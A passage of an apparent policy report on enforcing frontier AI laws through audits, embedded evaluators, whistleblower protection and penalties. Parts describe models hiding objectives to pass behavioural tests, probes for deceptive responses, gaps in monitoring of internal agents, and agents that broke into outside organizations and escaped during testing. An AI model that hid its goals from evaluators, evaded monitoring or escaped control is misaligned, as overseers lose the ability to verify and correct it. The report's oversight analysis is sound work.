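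This is a good argument against fixing methods in law, but a much weaker one for letting developers decide how much risk the public should bear. That decision depends on values as well as technical knowledge, and it doesn't go out of date every few months. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable risk and the manufacturer works out how to stay within it. Under FAA guidance, a system failure that could destroy an airliner should generally happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

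Nobody could verify such a number for an AI model today. But a government could decide which abilities require safeguards and how strong those safeguards have to be. For example, it could forbid the release of a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons unless skilled testers have spent a month trying to get around its safeguards and failed. Developers could change their safeguards whenever they found better ones, and the regulator could replace the testers' methods without asking the legislature to change the goal.

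### Signs that compliance is only formal

Officials can look for several signs that a developer is meeting a standard mainly on paper:

- The framework has never changed a decision. The developer can't name a release that it delayed, a feature that it restricted or a safeguard that it added because of a test result.
- Thresholds move shortly before a model would cross them, or many results fall just below the level that would trigger new duties.
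- The developer describes a model as less capable to regulators than to customers or investors.
- The model behaves noticeably better in tests than in records of actual use.
- The people responsible for risk have titles but little staff or computing power, or they see test results only after the company has set a release date.
- Reports on different models are nearly identical, even though the models have different abilities.
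- Year after year, the developer finds no cases in which it broke its own rules.

All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A developer that has never delayed a release may have a safety team that always finishes on time, and a company whose reports look similar may be using one good template. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if they appear when a delay would be most expensive. The public can spot a changed threshold or a repeated paragraph, but spotting most of the other signs requires access to the developer's internal records.

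## Check what developers report

When a developer breaks a rule, the regulator usually learns of it from the developer. Under the American state laws, developers run the tests, write the summaries and are the first to decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. The test logs, security records and internal messages that would reveal a violation are on the developer's servers.

Suppose a developer discovers that it skipped a test its framework requires. Reporting the lapse would cost it $10 million in fines and delays, while staying quiet would cost $50 million if the regulator found out. A company that considers only money will report the lapse if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20% ($10 million divided by $50 million). Without outside checks, that chance may be close to zero.

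Auditors, government inspectors and employees can raise that chance. The best evidence on auditors and inspectors comes from factories and other workplaces, where researchers could compare official reports with independent measurements.

### Auditors who depended on their clients

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants originally chose and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they could lose for an inaccurate report, and they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably making up their measurements.

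Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
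- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

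The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. This estimate depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The worst polluters probably responded most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Plants had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of them in the year before the study.

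Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the same plants got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomize that change separately. The changes may also depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

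### Inspectors who choose where to go

The same researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). Working with Gujarat's regulator, they doubled the inspection rate for half of a sample of 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator already sent inspectors where it expected to find the most pollution. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the targeted ones. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator still had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped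 it choose where to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not, all in dangerous industries. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (converted from logarithms) of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales.

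In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the study to a clinical trial. The Department of Labor is more cautious and rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The inspection agency chose workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw and had to build a comparison group by matching. A later study of federal inspections, some of them assigned at random, supports the result. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years, and that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

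It isn't clear why random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat. One possibility is that Gujarat's regulator rarely punished moderate violations severely, so a visit that uncovered one changed little. The two studies also measured different things.

Levine and colleagues took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims because companies' own injury logs can be unreliable. When the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for bad recordkeeping in the late 1980s, very large manufacturing plants began reporting injury rates more than twice as high as before. The first audits of AI developers could likewise raise the number of incidents reported.

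### What these results mean for AI audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Gujarat also required yearly audits by certified outside firms, and many of the results were false, so Illinois could have the same problem. Developers can pay for the audits, but an auditor's income should not depend on pleasing the developer. A state could charge each large developer a fee and choose the auditor itself. New York's AI office can already bill developers for its costs, so billing them for audits would not be a big step.

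Choosing auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because few organizations know enough to audit a frontier developer. The state could exclude organizations with conflicts of interest and choose at random from the short list that remains. Dependence on the company being checked is also a danger when a manufacturer's employees check its aircraft for the regulator, or when private regulators compete for clients.

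A second team should repeat some of the auditor's tests. Suppose an audit covers 50 tests and the auditor has misreported five of them. If the second team repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. This works best for tests with a clear result. In Gujarat, checking an auditor meant taking another sample from the same pipe, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

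Government inspectors should be free to follow their suspicions. There are so few frontier developers that an agency could visit them all, so the important choice is which records, models and employees to examine. A developer that knows in advance which tests inspectors will examine can prepare those and neglect the others. Some random checks are still useful for estimating how common problems are where nobody suspects any.

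### How much an auditor can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less of what the company says on trust and assess the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

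The proposal recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so even an excellent audit today can't rule out that the company misled the auditor about something important. If a law requires only "an audit", the public can't tell how much the auditor could see.

Auditors' access could include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Developers have good reasons to protect some of this information from competitors and spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

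They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the model changes. This is a weakness of yearly audits. An auditor could examine things that change slowly, such as management and security, once a year, and return whenever the developer releases a major new model or has a serious incident. More frequent audits would take more of the developer's staff time, and qualified auditors are already scarce.

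Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and could get more work if governments required audits. But the proposal includes a body that could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. This body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

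Outside evaluators used to mostly test the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

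Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that governments station in large banks, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a consulting firm that is also one of Anthropic's evaluators, has had a business partnership with the company since 2025.

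OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope. Some have published details of their projects, including Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

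| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety training and controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception |
| What the company can do to a report | Require redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and request a delay | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

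Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know that they are relying on METR's judgment. They would not know this if the company could edit a report silently.

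Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is not a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR; a bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government examiners.

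Gyges is right about the lack of authority. But METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report, and cutting off METR's access would probably attract attention too. Social ties are harder to avoid because most people who understand frontier models have worked with people who build them. A regulator could still bar evaluators from assessing the work of close friends, partners or recent employers. Accounting firms have similar rules.

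OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that limited projects fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The projects last only four months or six weeks, and the evaluator then needs OpenAI's agreement to continue, which could make it reluctant to criticize the company. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders may be able to tell if the next agreement is more restrictive.

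The bigger uncertainty is whether a bad finding would change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if it has little influence on development decisions. Neither company has to stop a training run because an evaluator objects. A law could give evaluators' warnings more force by requiring the developer to send them to the regulator and respond in writing before it continues training.

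### What tests of behavior can't establish

Even an independent auditor with plenty of time may not be able to verify some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that AI laws increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks dangerous properties, such as a hidden objective. An auditor can prove that a model has an ability by seeing the model use it. But a model that hides its objective during tests can produce the same answers as a model that has no such objective.

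Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would catch such a model half the time and never flag a model without one, a model that passes still has a 2.6% chance of having one. If the tests would catch it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.5%. If such a model can always recognize the tests and pass them, the chance stays at 5%. In general, with an initial probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability after a pass is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). But nobody knows *d* for a model that is trying to hide something.

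Auditors can get a rough idea of how well their methods work by planting hidden objectives in models and seeing whether other teams find them. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise in which teams with tools for examining the model did better than a team without access to the data. Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, though. Seth and Sankarapu also cite research in which probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that rate, most flags could be false alarms if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97% of deceptive responses would still be wrong about 91% of the responses it flagged.

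Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to settle the matter. They want laws to limit how much weight behavioral tests are given and evaluators to have access to models' internals. Both suggestions are sensible, since an auditor that sees only a model's answers can't use a probe on its internals.

One reply is that existing laws require less than the argument suggests. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. An auditor can check from records whether the developer followed the framework. The public may mistake a clean audit for proof that the model is safe, so the audit report should state which tests the auditor ran and how often they catch a deliberately planted problem.

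Auditors can also check protections that should work regardless of the model's goals, such as limits on its access to other computers and monitoring of its actions. METR reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Testers can find gaps like these without knowing a model's goals, and the developer can fix them.

### Employees as a source

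Employees may know about a breach long before an auditor arrives. They know which tests the company dropped and what managers said about the results. But speaking up can end their careers, and staff at AI companies may own shares worth millions of dollars. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

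SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

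The main criticism is that these protections cover too few people. They apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover a contractor who tests models, or a salesperson who notices that the company tells customers one thing and the state another. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. It helps less when the company's conduct is dangerous but legal, which is likely to be common when developers write their own safety thresholds.

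The list of protected recipients matters too, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

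The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have a fair reason to discipline someone for mishandling secrets, or it can use a confidentiality rule as an excuse. Either way, METR is a private organization, so it is not on SB 53's list of recipients to whom disclosures are protected. An employee who tells an outside evaluator something without the company's permission may therefore have little protection under the statute, even if the evaluator is there to look for that kind of information.

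Legislators could add evaluators to the list, provided that the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential. They could also reward informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Under SB 53, 30% of the largest fine for a violation would be $300,000, which may not persuade an employee with millions of dollars in shares. Protection would probably encourage reporting more than money would, especially if employees could speak to an auditor alone and the company never learned who had talked.

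### A checklist for judging an audit's independence

No experiment shows how to weight these questions for AI. An auditor that does badly on several of them may still find real problems, but a favorable report from it deserves less trust.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | A regulator or another outside body | The developer, after comparing several auditors |
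| Who pays? | A common fund, at a rate that covers the work | The developer, which decides whether to hire the auditor again |
| What other ties are there? | The auditor publishes them and excludes people with close ones | Shares, other contracts or recent jobs that come out later |
| Who decides what to examine? | The auditor, who can widen the scope | The developer, from a fixed list |
| How does the auditor get evidence? | Directly from systems and records | From summaries that the developer prepares |
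| Can employees talk freely? | Yes, in private and with legal protection | Only with a manager or lawyer present |
| Who can redact or delay the report? | The developer, for narrow reasons that the report states | The developer, for any reason and without disclosure |
| Who can end the work early? | Only an outside body, or the developer with a public explanation | The developer, in private |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | A second team repeats a random sample | Nobody |
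| What follows a bad finding? | The regulator sees it and the developer has to respond | The developer decides whether anybody hears about it |

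## Set penalties that change the decision

An honest audit can show that a developer skipped a test. Whether the developer runs the test next time depends partly on what happens after the auditor reports it.

### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that considers only money will obey a rule if *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. Before a company pays a fine, somebody has to notice the breach, the authority has to pursue it, and a court has to agree. If each step has a 60% chance of success, *p* is only about 22%.

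Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $60 billion could gain $300 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model sooner. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so the developer would still be $299 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover, or $1.8 billion in this case. At a 20% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $360 million, which is enough to deter the breach.

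The table applies the same test to other laws and bills. It assumes that the computing used to train the model cost $1 billion, and that the breach lasted a year and counts as one violation.

| Law or bill | Largest fine | In the example | Value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for a repeat | $0.6 million |
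| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $300 million for a repeat | $60 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed in Congress) | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million | $18 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.8 billion | $360 million |

The SB 1047 figures come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two Democratic senators introduced the federal bill in September 2026, and the figures for it come from *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

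Only the EU's fine would change this developer's decision, and it would not change every developer's. If the chance of punishment is 20%, a fine must reach $1.5 billion to outweigh a $300 million gain. A fine of 3% of turnover is that large only for companies with a turnover of at least $50 billion. A developer with a turnover of $5 billion and high hopes for its next model could be fined at most $150 million.

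A law could instead tie the fine to the gain. American federal criminal law, for example, lets courts fine an offender up to twice what it gained. A fine of that size deters a company only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 50%. If it thinks the chance is 20%, the fine would have to be at least five times the gain. The regulator would also have to estimate what an earlier release was worth, and the developer would dispute the estimate.

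### What counts as one violation

The most a company can be fined depends on how violations are counted as well as on the limit for each one. In 2015, American officials first accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests, in a case covering about 482,000 cars. The law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, so the theoretical maximum was about $18 billion. If the whole scheme had counted as a single violation with the same limit, the maximum would have been $37,500.

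SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The fine depends on how severe the violation is, but neither this clause nor the definitions in AGORA's copy of the law specify whether a framework that stays unpublished for 90 days counts as one violation or 90.

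The difference could determine whether the penalty deters developers. A developer that skipped a required assessment for a year would owe at most $1 million if the court counted one violation, and at most $365 million if it counted each day as a separate violation. Even the larger fine would outweigh the $300 million gain in the example only if the developer thought punishment was almost certain. A judge might also hesitate to read a daily fine into a statute that does not mention one, since other laws set daily fines explicitly. California's legislature could settle the question by adding one sentence to the statute.

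Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer accused of making a false statement has a defense if the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, which are likely when the science is unsettled, but it also makes punishment less likely for a developer that avoids learning things it might have to report.

The EU's rules tie the fine to turnover, so counting violations matters less. *Article 101* of the AI Act, which covers fines for general-purpose models, requires the European Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum fine applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. A developer that conceals a breach can therefore face a large fine even if the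 Commission never proves the breach.

### Why a larger fine may not deter more

Becker's formula suggests that a regulator could enforce any rule cheaply by inspecting rarely and imposing enormous fines. A 1% chance of a $50 billion fine has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine, but requires far fewer inspectors. In practice, very large fines have several problems.

A developer may be unable to pay the penalty, and as with liability, any amount above its assets adds no deterrence. A startup that expects to go bankrupt unless it releases its model before its competitors has even less to fear from a penalty.

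Courts may also refuse to uphold the fine, especially if nobody was hurt. Suppose judges would always uphold a $500 million fine for a missed test but would uphold a $1.8 billion fine only one time in ten. If the authority catches 20% of breaches, the smaller fine is the stronger deterrent, with an expected penalty of $100 million compared with $36 million for the larger one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under the AI Act. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position, and an EU court annulled the fine on appeal in 2022.

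That case also shows how long a company may wait to learn what it owes. The Commission can impose a fine under the AI Act up to five years after the conduct, and steps in an investigation interrupt that period, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the developer in the example discounts future money at 10% a year, a $1.8 billion fine five years away is equivalent to about $1.1 billion today. With a 20% chance of being fined, its expected cost is $224 million, so the breach is profitable after all. The executives who made the decision may also have left by then.

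A different problem with small fines is that people may treat them as a price. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten day-care centers in Israel for their paper *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When six of the centers started charging parents about $3 for collecting a child late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents may have felt less guilty about keeping the teachers waiting once they could pay for it. Staff at a frontier developer may likewise feel obliged to follow a safety rule until they learn that they can break it for a $1 million fine.

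Supporters of modest fines can argue that a developer found to have broken a safety law would lose far more in reputation, but the evidence suggests that this depends on who was hurt. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much in reputation as in legal penalties. But when Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that broke environmental laws, the companies' shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties took, which left little sign of any reputational loss. Investors who have been lied to stop trusting the company, whereas pollution mostly harms people who were never its customers. A developer that lied to its customers about safety might therefore lose heavily even without a fine, while one that endangered strangers might not.

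A penalty can also take back the time a developer gained. If a developer skipped a three-month test, the authority could order it to withdraw the model until it had run the test. This works even on a company with no money to pay a fine, and it takes effect sooner than a fine that goes through years of appeals. But if the authority catches only one such breach in five, the withdrawal would have to last five times as long as the test, or about 15 months, to deter the breach, and customers who had done nothing wrong would bear part of the loss.

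### Escalating against repeat offenders

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and become harsher only when a company does not cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid with advice and warnings at the wide base, where most cases end. The higher levels are civil fines, criminal penalties, license suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the license. A company that corrects its behavior moves back down.

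The approach spares companies that made an honest mistake, so they have less reason to hide it. It also saves the most expensive legal work for the few that ignore milder measures. But persuasion works only if the company believes that the regulator could impose the harshest penalties.

Escalation can also make up for a low maximum fine. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a regulator with limited penalties can get more compliance by treating companies with a bad record more strictly than the rest. Suppose a developer gains $20 million a year by skipping tests, the chance of getting caught is 20% and the largest fine is $10 million. The expected fine is only $2 million, so the developer skips the tests. Now suppose getting caught also means two years under close supervision, which costs the developer $50 million a year in delays and staff time. The expected penalty rises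 to $22 million (20% of $110 million), so the developer runs the tests.

American air-pollution regulators label the plants with the most serious or persistent violations "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until the plants fix their problems. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used data on plants in seven industries to estimate how much owners would spend to avoid fines and this label. When they simulated a system that collected the same total in fines but ignored each plant's record, pollution damage was 164% higher than under the existing system. Plants in the existing system invest in cleaner equipment partly because one more violation could make them high priority violators.

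This figure comes from a model of how plants behave, and nobody has run the experiment. Escalation is also less useful for frontier AI. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states supervise thousands of plants and have to choose which ones to watch, while an AI regulator could watch every frontier developer closely from the start. Plants also commit many small violations that a regulator can learn from before anything terrible happens, whereas an AI developer's first serious breach could be catastrophic. An AI regulator should therefore start at the bottom of the pyramid for a late report, but much higher for a stolen model or a concealed test result.

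Facebook's history with the Federal Trade Commission shows the strength and limits of escalating penalties. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had misled users about privacy. It paid no fine but accepted a binding order. The commission later found that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before. A first offense would not have brought a penalty that large. Yet Facebook's share price rose on the day news of the settlement came out, probably because investors had expected something worse.

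SB 53 gives California very few ways to escalate penalties. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million or not sue, and repeat offenders face no harsher status. New York triples the maximum after the first violation. Making a developer that breaks its framework pay for an independent audit and report every month could be a stronger deterrent than doubling California's fine.

### What the EU has done since August

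The EU has the most complete set of enforcement steps. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can talk with a developer before it demands anything, and can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

In the last week of August 2026, the Commission's AI Office began by asking developers of some of the most advanced models how they kept people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

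The Commission's tone hardened as more became known about AI agents that had broken into outside organizations. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents of loss of control. In November, it asked the two companies for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

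As of December 6, the Commission had announced no further action. Bloomberg reported that it could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or that the opening could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (both accounts are in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

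| Step | What it involves | Position with OpenAI and Anthropic on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Answers by a deadline, with fines for misleading ones | Sent, and replies under review |
| Evaluation of a model | Officials or their experts test it, with up to the access that employees have or more | Not announced |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission opens a case that could end in a fine | Possible in December or January |
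| Preliminary findings | The developer sees the case against it and has at least 21 days to reply | Not reached |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover, with review by the Court of Justice | Not reached |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer has to limit the model or take it off the market | Not requested |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to take urgent interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. The Commission can therefore act quickly against a dangerous model, while a fine will probably take much longer.

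The main legal doubt is whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the act extends to such failures. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had given incomplete answers, which the act penalizes directly. Nothing made public suggests that either company did so.

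If the Commission brings a case about testing and loses, developers will know that the most dangerous stage of their work is largely outside its authority. They may assume the same if it avoids the question, but legislators would at least learn from a loss what to change.

### The American states and a warning from New York City

No state appears to have punished anyone under a frontier AI law yet. Only California's is in force, and there is no public sign that the attorney general has brought a case.

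In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A court might well accept that, so the vague wording lowers the chance of punishment. Even if the state had sued and won, it could have collected at most $1 million for one violation.

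New York City's Local Law 144, an older law, got little enforcement for years. It requires employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to have the tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer more than $500,000.

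For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

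The state comptroller's office then audited the city department responsible and published the results in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

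The weak point of this New York City law was detection, not the daily fines. The department waited for complaints from applicants who usually didn't know that software had rejected them, so the chance of punishment was close to zero. California's SB 53 has small fines, and its breaches are also hard to detect because the public can see little of what happens inside a developer. But California has much less excuse for missing a breach, because it has only a handful of companies to watch, while New York City has many thousands of employers.

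### How lenient to be at first

A new regulator has good reasons to hold back on penalties. Some requirements are unclear, and a company that tried to follow them should not pay millions for guessing wrong. The regulator also needs information from developers, who will share it more freely if they don't expect every admission to become evidence. And it needs to win its first cases. The EU built in some leniency by making its rules apply a year before the Commission could enforce them. Mätzler, who represents AI providers in Europe, describes supervision in that year as very cooperative.

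A fine deters developers less after they see breaches go unpunished. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the regulator is serious and would punish 60% of known breaches, and an even chance that it would never punish any. The developer then puts the chance of punishment at 30%, so the $1.8 billion fine in the example amounts to an expected penalty of $540 million. If a rival commits a well-known breach and isn't punished, the developer becomes less confident that the regulator is serious and lowers its estimate to 17%, which reduces the expected penalty to $309 million. After a second unpunished breach, the expected penalty falls to $149 million, and skipping the safety step becomes profitable.

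The calculation assumes that outsiders see only whether the regulator punishes a breach. But a regulator that is lenient about the fine could still show that it noticed the breach, by publishing a finding that the developer broke the rule, setting a deadline for fixing the problem and stating what will happen if the developer misses it. Developers would then have less reason to conclude that nobody is enforcing the law. New York City's department did very little of this, so its record is stronger evidence against inaction than against leniency.

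In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups ask the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market. That would be premature until officials have read the answers. But the Hugging Face breach happened in July, and the developers have trained and released new models since. If the Commission decides not to open proceedings, it should publish its reasons, especially if it concludes that the law does not cover testing. Otherwise, developers elsewhere may reasonably conclude that they will face no legal consequences if their AI agents break into another company's systems.

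## Keep the regulator competent and independent

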